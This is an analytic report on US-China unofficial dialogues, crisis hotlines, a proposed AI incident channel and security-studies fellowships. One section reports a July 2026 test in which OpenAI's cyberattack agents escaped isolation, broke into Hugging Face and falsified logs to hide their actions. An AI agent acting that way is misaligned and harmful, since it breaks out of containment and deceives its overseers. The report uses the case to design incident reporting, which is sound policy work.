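Sometimes the sponsor pulls out instead. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency ended its sessions with China in March 2020. The Cipher Brief's *What the Chinese Think They Know About US Nuclear Strategy* attributes this to declining Chinese participation and the Trump administration's frustration that China would not join official arms control talks with the United States and Russia. This suggests that Reuters and Santoro, who stressed different causes, each described part of what happened. Six months after the sessions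 ended, a dozen American and Chinese experts held a two-day workshop to review years of nuclear dialogues and look for openings. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), published that November, assessed Pacific Forum's own series. Such a review costs little compared with another year of meetings, and donors should probably ask for one more often.

### Better estimates of a rival's intentions

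The most common argument for dialogues is that they correct mistakes, some of them very basic, about what the other side wants. For example, Chinese participants sometimes overestimate how much control an American president has over Congress or the press, so they may mistake a hostile newspaper article for a message from the White House. Each side also tends to think its own signals are clearer than they are and to suspect bad faith when the other side misreads them.

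For a dialogue to help, the delegates must know something worth learning, the information must reach analysts, and the analysts must be willing to change their minds. The last condition fails more often than advocates of dialogues admit. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, wrote that even when intelligence found no evidence of offensive American work, "there could be no doubt that such work continued". Founders Pledge suggests that exchanges between experts might have prevented the huge Soviet programme that followed. That may be right, but officials who remained suspicious after finding no evidence would probably have dismissed the American scientists too.

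Some people think US-China relations have already reached this point. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two governments that have little trust in what the other says and increasingly believe the other responds only to strength. On this view, diplomacy can at best provide a buffer. RAND's researchers also think mistrust is stifling unofficial dialogues, but they recommend a new one on how the two countries could coexist in the long term.

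Many conveners hope that personal contact will itself reduce hostility. They cite research in social psychology, including a 2006 meta-analysis that found a modest correlation (about −0.2) between contact and prejudice. Founders Pledge rightly declines to rely on this work. Many of the studies concern situations such as students sharing a dormitory, and prejudice may not be what divides two nuclear powers. Goodwill among a dozen delegates also may not spread to their governments.

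### How much a reassurance is worth

Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that China would keep its no-first-use pledge even while losing a war over Taiwan. A Chinese delegate assures her that it would. How much should his assurance change her estimate?

Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her existing odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if China would keep the pledge ÷ chance of hearing it if China would not)

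The analyst's old odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Say a delegate would give the reassurance 95% of the time if it were true. If it were false, a delegate under instruction would still give it 85% of the time, while one who knew the plans and spoke freely would give it only 30%. The analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that this delegate is under instruction. The chance of hearing the reassurance if it is false is therefore 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30%, or 74%. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 74, or about 1.28, which raises her odds to about 3 to 1, so she should move from 70% to 75%.

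The table shows how the answer changes with the kind of evidence. All the numbers are invented.

| What the analyst learns | Chance of this if China would keep the pledge | Chance of this if it would not | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate certainly under instruction gives the reassurance | 95% | 85% | 72% |
| Delegate probably under instruction gives it | 95% | 74% | 75% |
| Well-informed delegate who speaks freely gives it | 95% | 30% | 88% |
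| Delegate certainly under instruction fails to give it | 5% | 15% | 44% |
| China takes a reassuring step that outsiders can check | 40% | 10% | 90% |

Hearing no reassurance changes her estimate much more than hearing the one she expected. Dialogues are therefore worth attending even when the other side's statements are predictable, since a change in the script may matter. She also has to avoid counting the same instruction more than once. If ten delegates repeat one line on instruction, her estimate should still be 72%. If she treats them as ten independent witnesses, she will arrive at 88%, as though a single well-informed delegate had spoken freely.

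Few scholars have seen their country's war plans, so even a sincere delegate may give much the same answer whether or not the pledge would hold.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the reverse problem of how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They class private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", because a state gives up nothing by making them, but still regard them as noisy evidence. Consistent statements over a long period count for more. The paper also points out that a state's intentions can change as its leaders change or its power grows, so an analyst who correctly judges what a rival wants today may be wrong about what it will want in a later crisis. Regular meetings help a little, because they let the analyst update that judgment.

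A state can offer stronger reassurance by taking an action that a hostile state would be reluctant to take. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* includes credible demonstration in its definition of reassurance. Participants in an unofficial dialogue cannot take such an action themselves, but they can discuss which actions the other side would find convincing.

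### Other routes into policy

A shared vocabulary is a more modest aim. After frustrating early rounds, the experts in Santoro's account stopped debating the issues and went back to basic facts and definitions. The US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterparts published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms in 2008, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council later produced one under Chinese leadership. Brookings and Tsinghua University have done similar work on AI.

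Glossaries help when two sides disagree because they use words differently, but much less when the words conceal a real disagreement. American experts tend to use "strategic stability" narrowly, for the prevention of nuclear crises and arms races, whereas their Chinese counterparts extend it to the whole of foreign policy. No official document had defined the term when Santoro was writing. Knowing this is useful before signing a statement in support of strategic stability, but a glossary entry will not settle what China wants from the United States.

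Outside experts can also solve technical problems for officials. The best-known example is the Pugwash proposal to detect secret nuclear tests with sealed seismic instruments. Founders Pledge borrowed its phrase "diplomatic subsidy" from a theory of lobbying, in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them to get more done. Likewise, technical help from outsiders works if officials on both sides want an agreement and are stuck on the details. If one side does not want an agreement, a technical solution only removes an excuse for refusing one. Outsiders may also lack the classified information they need. They may represent just one school of thought among experts, so donors should avoid funding the same group every time.

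Dialogues can support official talks through trial balloons, which are ideas that officials ask unofficial participants to raise for them. The other side usually has to suspect that an official is behind the idea to take it seriously enough to answer. But if it is too sure, the official can no longer plausibly deny involvement. The other side can also mistake a professor's own proposal for a signal from the White House.

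Some statistical evidence suggests that official and unofficial efforts complement each other. Founders Pledge cites a study by Tobias Böhmelt which found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when combined with unofficial tracks. Founders Pledge gives this little weight, since governments may put more effort of every kind into the disputes that are easiest to settle. The study also concerned mediation in conflicts, which differs considerably from talks between two nuclear powers at peace.

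A dialogue may preserve progress when a government changes. A president might lose an election just as talks on a dangerous technology are advancing, and the successor might have no interest in them. Unofficial participants could continue the discussions for four years, perhaps joined by some of the officials who had just lost their jobs, so that a later administration would not have to start again.

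An unofficial dialogue depends on its participants still having access to officials after a change of government. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left. A group made up of one party's former officials may have excellent access for four years and almost none for the next four. Including Republicans matters particularly because the US Senate has to approve treaties, and Republican presidents have found it easier to get them through. An administration could also make it difficult to hold talks with China at all, and no choice of participants fully protects against that.

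Finally, a dialogue can put a neglected risk on the agenda in a closed political system. Founders Pledge considers this the strongest argument. A foundation competes with fewer voices in Beijing than in Washington, and a respected scientist who returns from a dialogue worried about AI may be able to reach the Chinese leadership fairly directly. Matthew Evangelista, who studied Soviet scientists' contacts with the West, argued that the concentration of power in Moscow sometimes helped new ideas, because a general secretary who liked one could impose it on a hostile military and defence industry.

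The same concentration of power also lets one person block an idea they dislike. The argument rests more on an analogy with the Soviet Union than on Chinese evidence, and Founders Pledge admits that the two countries differ in many ways. Li Bin's account offers a little support from China. He valued unofficial dialogues partly because they got the missile force, other Chinese organisations and individual experts to discuss nuclear strategy with one another, which would be a benefit even if the foreign participants learned nothing.

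### Risks and safeguards

Intelligence services almost certainly collect information at unofficial dialogues. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. Their presence may get a message to Beijing quickly, but it also puts everything else a participant knows at risk. Organisers therefore warn delegates beforehand that their counterparts may also be gathering intelligence.

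Disinformation is harder to deal with. A delegate who exaggerates his country's military AI could speed up the arms race that the dialogue was meant to slow. Participants can ask how a claim could be verified, and those who brief officials can mark claims made without evidence. Analysts can compare what they hear in several dialogues with other sources, such as satellite images or data on trade in computer hardware. But organisers of different dialogues have coordinated very little so far, so a false story told in several of them might seem confirmed.

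States have also used unofficial contacts to influence opinion abroad. During the Cold War, the Soviet and East German security services funded Western peace groups and placed agents in them. Suspicion alone can do damage. One official in the Reagan administration described Pugwash's leaders as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Organisers should find out who funds them. They also have to avoid looking like an influence operation, since officials in Beijing may reject a concern about AI if it seems to be a foreign idea. It helps to ask Chinese experts what they think of a problem instead of telling them what to do about it.

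Unofficial talks can confuse official ones, especially if the other side mistakes a private proposal for a government's position. Keeping officials informed reduces this risk and is also sensible because of the US Logan Act. Organisers need to state that they represent only themselves, and those in other countries should check whether similar laws apply to them. These steps do not resolve the complaint of some American policymakers that the United States has to make concessions just to get China to talk, though private donors can at least refuse to make concessions to get a meeting of their own.

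### Which AI topics are safe to discuss

Participants in talks about AI may also give away knowledge that helps a rival build dangerous systems. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, examines which subjects avoid this risk and separates two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" spreads information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals how capable a country's or company's systems already are, against its government's wishes.

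Safety research can cause proliferation because some of it makes AI more useful. For example, developers train models with human feedback to make them behave as intended, but the same technique makes a model a better tool for whoever owns it, including an army. Disclosure can also be indirect. If an employee mentions that their company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may infer that the models are close to having it.

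Guest and Williams judged a topic lower-risk if people could discuss it usefully without unpublished information about technical details or capabilities. The table gives their main examples.

| Theme | Lower-risk topics | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
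| National regulation | Whether one regulator works better than several | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased systems |
| International rules | New institutions, and "red lines" that no developer should cross | Evidence from unreleased systems |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms on what researchers publish, and a possible body like the IAEA | How companies protect their models from theft |
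| Causes of accidents and misuse | Published research, such as work on models that deceive their users | Safety failures that a company has not disclosed |
| Technical safety | How to keep AI systems safe when they interact, stop them seeking power, or detect unusual behaviour | Methods that also make systems more capable |

They also included rules for testing models, and technical details of tests for abilities that could help a model evade human oversight.

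The technical row needs the most explanation because it allows rivals to share some engineering knowledge. Research on how systems interact is less likely to make any one of them more powerful. It also addresses a problem that neither country can solve alone, since an accident might involve both American and Chinese systems. Guest and Williams give the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms disrupted financial markets, as an early example. Participants might still reveal something about their own systems while explaining how a method applies to them.

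It is less clear that disclosure would make an AI race worse. In one formal model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities increases the danger, but in a later one this happens only when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. Guest and Williams therefore base their case for caution mainly on national security. A rival that knows a country's weaknesses can exploit them, and a rival that is more certain of the country's strength may act more boldly.

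The list is a sensible place to start, but it leaves the hardest decisions to conveners. Guest and Williams considered only leaks that arise from the agenda, not whether attending makes people easier targets for espionage. They did not try to decide how much leakage a safer technology would justify. They also acknowledge that several of these conversations would be more productive if participants could draw on unpublished findings. Company researchers who have seen unreleased models fail may have the most useful things to say about AI accidents, but they also have the most sensitive information to reveal. A convener who invites them should probably agree with their employers beforehand on what they can discuss, and accept that they won't be able to share some of the best examples.

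## Hotlines, notifications and other ways to stop escalation

A small, ambiguous incident, such as a collision at sea or an unannounced missile launch, can grow into a war if the other side assumes the worst. Its leaders think they have little time, so they respond before they can check what happened, and their response looks like aggression to a country that may only have had an accident.

Something like this could have happened in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. Soviet leaders could easily have thought the aircraft were going to bomb Egypt, which they supported. President Johnson used a hotline set up four years earlier to tell the Soviet premier where the aircraft were going and why. Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have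 done without the message.

Each escalation-control mechanism tries to interrupt one or more of these steps.

| Step | What might interrupt it |
|---|---|
| An ambiguous event | Rules for ships and aircraft; checks on nuclear systems against error |
| A worst-case reading | Advance notice of launches and exercises; a prompt explanation of an accident |
| Too little time to check | A line that staff already operate and test |
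| A counter-move | Direct contact between leaders |

### The Cold War arrangements

RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, traces the Moscow-Washington hotline to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when each side had to wait for the other's messages to be decoded and translated. The two governments agreed on the line in June 1963. It carried text by teletype rather than voice, which gave leaders time to read a message carefully before they answered. Freeman and McFarland (2026) write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that Washington and Moscow used the line dozens of times during the Cold War. They quote Caspar Weinberger, then US defence secretary, who in 1983 called it "invaluable in major crises".

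The idea of a hotline came partly from outside government. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, was one of several people who proposed a direct line, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, campaigned for one from 1960. Neither man needed a large grant. The missile crisis probably did more than either of them to persuade the two governments, though it helped that people had already proposed the idea.

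The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 deals with an earlier step in escalation, the ambiguous event. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some of them collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and gave them signals to announce what they were about to do. The two navies also met every year to go over complaints.

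People who have studied the agreement generally think it made dangerous encounters rarer. Better relations in the early 1970s may partly explain this, but the annual meetings continued when relations worsened in the 1980s. Naval officers did much of the negotiating and then ran the system, so the agreement is weak evidence that outside experts or foundations are needed. It does suggest that arrangements last longer when their users see a practical benefit.

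Outside experts had more influence on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea with a working group that included former officials and scholars. William Ury and Richard Smoke, who worked on nuclear crises at Harvard, developed a related proposal in a study for the US arms control agency. Some of these early proposals called for Americans and Soviets to work side by side in a crisis centre. The governments instead set up a centre in each capital with a narrower role, exchanging notices of missile launches and other information required by treaties.

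The American centre is part of the State Department. Its director is a State Department official and its deputy director is a senior military officer, traditionally from the Air Force, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Most of its work is routine, which is an advantage, because staff who regularly exchange notices know that the line works and who is at the other end. In November 2024 Russia used the channel to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine, even though Washington had long since broken off its wider talks with Moscow on strategic stability.

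### Why China often does not answer

The United States and China have set up many hotlines and other arrangements to stop escalation, but these have a poor record in crises. Freeman and McFarland list a presidential telephone link announced in 1998, a defence telephone link agreed in 2008 and extended to video in 2015, and a cybercrime hotline from 2016. In 2014 the two governments also agreed to notify each other of major military activities and adopted rules of behaviour for encounters between their forces.

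| Event | American attempt at contact | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton called President Jiang | Refused the call for several days |
| 2001, collision of a US intelligence plane and a Chinese fighter | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | Answered after 12 hours |
| 2016, Chinese seizure of a US underwater drone | US radio messages to the Chinese ship | Acknowledged the messages, then ignored them |
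| 2020, Chinese fears of an American attack | General Milley used the defence link | Took the call |
| 2022, Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | The defence secretary and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | No contact |
| 2023, US shooting-down of a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary used the defence link | Refused the call |

The list may make the hotlines look worse than they are, because refused calls are more likely to be reported than successful ones. But Washington had believed that the defence link was meant for incidents much like the balloon incident.

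One explanation is organisational. Freeman and McFarland describe a Chinese system in which orders flow down more easily than information flows up. A junior official who talks to a foreign government risks an accusation of foreign influence, so nobody wants to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. This explanation fits the 12-hour wait in 2001 quite well.

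This does not explain China's response in the balloon incident, when its defence ministry did not ask for more time but complained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere". Chinese leaders apparently see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for American ships and aircraft to take risks near China. On this view, answering promptly would help Washington continue the operations that Beijing wants to stop. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and a reassuring call would give up some of that advantage.

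Differences in power may matter too. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China cannot risk being as open as Moscow was, because it lacks the rough military parity that Moscow had with Washington. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing gives priority to building its retaliatory forces and keeping them secret. On either argument, China might become more willing to use hotlines as its arsenal grows, though a larger arsenal also makes a failure more dangerous.

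The contrast between 2020 and 2023 is probably the best clue. In 2020 China thought an attack might be coming and wanted reassurance, whereas in 2023 it was angry but had no particular reason to expect a war. If this reading is right, hotlines may work when China is most afraid. They would still do little at the earlier stage, when an accident and a long silence can push both sides into positions that are hard to back down from.

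China's willingness to negotiate a new hotline is also weak evidence that it will use one. The presidential link followed a 1996 confrontation over Taiwan, and a crisis communications group followed a period of bad relations in 2020. Freeman and McFarland conclude that Beijing values these negotiations as a way to repair relations after a crisis. That is a real benefit, but funders should not assume that a signed agreement means a channel will work.

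Freeman and McFarland suggest several channels that might survive a crisis better, including low-profile meetings between designated officials. The US and Chinese governments held regular talks like this from the 1950s, when they did not recognise each other. The talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches", but some people credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points. Freeman and McFarland also propose a non-political coordinator for China, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay in place when administrations change.

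Christian Ruhl, who has worked on catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, has proposed a hotline that carries only text. It would be easier to protect from damage during a war. It could also let a junior official acknowledge a message without replying to it, so the sender would know it had arrived. This could help if the organisational explanation for China's silence is right, but not if Beijing had decided to stay silent to make a point.

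Unofficial dialogues could provide another channel. In November 2023, half a dozen of the most senior retired American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing, a week before President Biden was due to meet President Xi. According to The Wire China (2024), Pentagon and White House officials asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese side. Some institutions that support such dialogues have depended on Congress for money, which makes them vulnerable. Freeman and McFarland regret the closure of the US Institute of Peace, where both used to work, and the decline of the Wilson Center, which also received public money. Foundations could replace some of the funding, though perhaps not the official connections that made these bodies useful.

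### The 2020 warning

Advocates of unofficial dialogue most want to claim the 2020 call as an example, but Founders Pledge's account of it relies on one unnamed former policymaker. Freeman and McFarland also write that the success was "partly attributable" to unofficial participants who passed Chinese concerns to the Pentagon. Their account may not be independent. Elsewhere in the same article they draw on the work of Ruhl, who has written about these dialogues for Founders Pledge, so both accounts could come from the same interview.

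The evidence for what happened afterwards is much better. Milley's memorandum, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, records a call to General Li Zuocheng on 30 October 2020 and another in January 2021. According to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*, the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military confirms that Mark Esper, the defence secretary, told Milley to make the October call. Axios' *Pentagon confirms top general reassured China during last days of Trump* (2021) reported that Milley's spokesperson also confirmed that Milley had reassured Li. Nobody seriously disputes that the fears existed or that American leaders responded to them.

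Interviews by The Washington Times (2021) suggest that Esper had a Pentagon official open a back channel to the Chinese military weeks before Milley acted, because of intelligence that Beijing feared an attack. But a former official told the newspaper that senior officials knew of no such intelligence. The two militaries also held official discussions on crisis communication in the last week of October, according to Reuters' *Chinese, U.S. military chiefs hold crisis communication, says China defence ministry* (2020).

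An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese military took its concerns to American military attachés in Beijing during a later scare, after an American admiral visited Taipei in November. The account shows that the Chinese military could use an official route when it wanted to, but it does not show how the October warning arrived.

Responsible Statecraft (2021) cites an unnamed source who said that the Chinese side should avoid discussing an "October surprise", meaning an American attack to influence the election. If that instruction reached the scholars and retired officers who attend unofficial dialogues, anyone who raised the subject with Americans probably had permission, so the Americans would have heard something closer to a message than to gossip.

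Unofficial dialogues were probably one of several sources, and it is impossible to say how much they added. They may have added a lot if officials disagreed about the intelligence, since a report from people who had spoken to well-placed Chinese experts could have settled the argument, but this is a guess. A funder can reasonably cite the episode to show that a dialogue can carry a warning, but should not claim that a dialogue prevented a war.

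### Guarding against error and keeping humans in control

Governments can prevent some ambiguous events without a rival's agreement. In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and command arrangements for ways they could fail. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in 2021. NTI, which Nunn co-founded, has promoted such reviews for years.

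AI gives a reviewer more to check. A warning officer may see only the conclusion of a program that has already sorted the satellite and radar data. The review could ask whether the officer can look at the underlying data, and what happens if the program is wrong or someone has tampered with it. The results would normally be secret, so a rival would learn little from them. This matters less than it would for a promise, because a safer system reduces risk even if the rival doesn't believe it is safer.

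The promises remain very general. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a broader understanding that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

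VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding did not appear in any written statement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's account is vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said that Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", which is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it.

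Even in Bessent's version, the important words are undefined. A commander who has 30 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is "involved", and so is an officer who set the rules for a swarm of drones the week before. The word "major" is also a problem, because the escalation described above often starts with a minor incident. For example, an autonomous boat ramming a coastguard vessel may lead to a major operation.

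Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. He also said that the field lacks concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Supplying them would be a modest but useful job for outside experts. Dialogue organizers could present ten such scenarios, ask each delegation which decisions a person would have to make, and compare the answers.

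Statements by larger groups of countries have been no more specific. In 2024 the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for a resolution on military AI, with Russia and North Korea against, but its resolutions do not bind members. The United States, China and Russia held their first three-way summit in Shenzhen on the same day as the Trump-Xi meeting. Their joint statement announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the statement set out no steps for managing those risks.

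The announcement still has some value. Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual condition for negotiating, which is that the other two countries first make deep cuts in their arsenals. He also urged the three countries to keep channels open and create mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Given the history of unanswered calls, the details of any such mechanism will be more informative than the request for one.

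The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit in the United States, runs a project called CATALINK, which aims to build a resilient communications system that leaders around the world could use to prevent or contain a conflict. Ordinary networks may fail during a war, when leaders most need to reach each other. A sturdier system would help most if the fighting had damaged the usual lines and both sides wanted to talk. It would not have changed the unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing, which mostly had political causes.

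IST's staff seem to recognise this. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

### What the AI incident channel has settled

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for incidents involving AI. The Chinese government confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one says "SI incidents" and the Chinese one says "AI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it would help if both governments used the same term for the incidents they plan to warn each other about.

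Neither text defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Bessent said in a November speech that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that the governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported.

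Little had changed by December. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but there was no public sign that the channel was working. It was unclear whether the next round of the AI dialogue, due in November, had taken place as a separate meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The two governments have therefore agreed that a channel should exist but have settled almost nothing about how it should work.

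Outside experts had proposed such a channel before September. Lawfare published an argument that governments need an AI hotline to contain accidents, because efforts to prevent them will sometimes fail. Elmgren and Koh of the think tank IAPS published their design after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, by which time the governments had already announced an AI dialogue. These proposals may have reached officials, but no public evidence shows that they caused the agreement. They are more likely to influence the details, which the governments have yet to work out.

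### A test case from July 2026

An incident that summer gives some idea of what the details would have to cover. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks by themselves, could perform cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing.

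Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies were American, so the incident did not create an international crisis, but it could have if the agents had broken into a Chinese platform.

Experts have suggested quite different thresholds for triggering a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Kyle Chan of Brookings gave theirs to VOA.

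| Suggested trigger | Source | Would the intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gains unauthorised access to online resources in either country | Triolo | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital | Chan | Probably not |
| A sudden event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response | Elmgren and Koh | Doubtful |

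A low threshold would produce many notices about minor intrusions, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would have excluded an attack by hundreds of agents that looked coordinated and hostile. To prevent escalation, a better test than the amount of damage may be whether the other side could mistake the event for a deliberate attack. A fairly harmless intrusion into a military network could meet that test more easily than an expensive accident at a bank.

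A government can only report AI incidents it knows about. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Bills that would do so have stalled in Congress. A voluntary accord that leading companies signed with the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but not to tell a regulator about them. The federal centre that tests AI models has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

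China has more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff. Many of its most experienced specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models. So in both countries, notification depends on a company detecting the problem, understanding it and deciding to report it.

In the July case, the United States could not have volunteered a warning until a week after the attack ended. China would have had to ask first, so the channel should carry questions from the victim as well as admissions from the source.

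Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies because China tends to suspend military contacts when it is angry. The existing defence link is also slow, since a call requires 48 hours' notice. They suggest the State Department and the federal testing centre on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China on the Chinese side. They think the Cyberspace Administration's technical knowledge and closeness to senior leaders would let notices reach experts without first going up the political chain.

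This is the most doubtful part of their proposal. If Freeman and McFarland are right about why Chinese officials stay silent, a civilian official would be just as reluctant as a military officer to answer before the leadership had taken a position. Ruhl's acknowledgement of receipt might solve part of the problem. The two governments could also agree in advance on a few technical questions that staff may answer without permission, such as whether an attack is still going on.

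Elmgren and Koh want staff to use the channel for routine exchanges, as the nuclear centres do. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose making notification part of a standing dialogue in which the two countries would also agree on definitions, share information and review past incidents. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the United States and China signed in 1998. Regular meetings under that agreement have helped maintain contact, but China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

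Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command and control. A president might have to decide whether an attack has begun while a technical office is still checking logs, so the channel needs a rule for passing such notices to the leaders' hotline.

A full explanation of the July attack would have to describe how the agents got out of their test environment and what they could do. That would help the victim, but it would also reveal what an unreleased system can do and perhaps how to copy the attack. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A first notice could probably leave out most of that detail, because the victim mainly needs to know whether anyone ordered the attack, whether it has stopped and how to block it.

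Officials can give a false notice in good faith. If Beijing had asked about the attack on 14 July, American officials would have checked with the military and the intelligence agencies and answered that the United States was not responsible. Six days later they would have learned that an American company's agents had done it. Their answer would have looked like a lie, and Beijing would have had good reason to discount the next one. Officials therefore need to be able to say that they do not know yet, and to distinguish "no agency ordered this" from "this did not come from our country".

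The falsified logs make this harder, because a sender could unknowingly pass on false information from its own machines. A government could also lie and describe a deliberate attack as an accident. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial attacks by states from the channel, which sensibly keeps its scope narrow, but in the early hours the victim usually cannot tell whether an attack is one of these. Evidence that the victim can check on its own systems, such as instructions that stop the attack, would be worth more than any assurance about intentions.

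Under Elmgren and Koh's design, nothing would happen if a side failed to send a notice, because the channel is voluntary. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, and an enforceable duty to notify would be hard to verify. The review that Godek and Elmgren propose could at least let one side ask why it had heard nothing. Companies and victims may also reveal an incident themselves, as Hugging Face did four days before OpenAI identified the cause. The channel would add most when neither side wants to make an incident public, but that is also when the temptation to stay silent is strongest.

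## University teaching, fellowships and research centres

A notice on an AI incident channel will help only if the official who reads it can tell a malfunction from an attack and knows something about the government that sent it. Few people know both subjects. For more than fifty years, foundations have paid universities to train people who might do similar jobs.

A university course on AI and nuclear risk is cheap to fund and reaches many students, most of whom will never work on the subject. Doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships pay people to study it full time. Mid-career fellowships let officials or scientists leave their jobs for a year, or give former officials somewhere to work until they return to government. Summer schools bring together young researchers from several countries. A chair pays for a professor, and a research centre gives all these people a place to work and often runs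 its own journal or seminar series.

Advocates hope that some of the people they train will enter government, and that specialists in rival states will misunderstand each other less if they have learned the same concepts. They also want experts to be trained before a crisis or a new leader suddenly makes an agreement possible, because a government cannot then wait five years for someone to finish a doctorate.

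### The centres that Ford built

In the early 1970s Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament, worried that the scientists who had come to arms control from the Second World War would retire without successors. McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean who ran the Ford Foundation, agreed. According to local legend, they sketched a solution on a napkin over martinis.

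In March 1973 Ford's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on international security and arms control. The first grants went to Harvard, Cornell, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and an institute in Geneva. Bundy skipped many of the foundation's usual procedures, which sped up the programme but favoured people he already knew.

Harvard's programme supported 11 fellows in its first year and 21 in its second. In 1977 Ford gave another $4 million to turn it into a permanent centre. Part of the money was for an endowment, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*. Doty said he hoped the centre would train people to deal with international issues in their working lives, the newspaper reported in *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. More than 400 research fellows passed through in the first 25 years, or about 16 a year.

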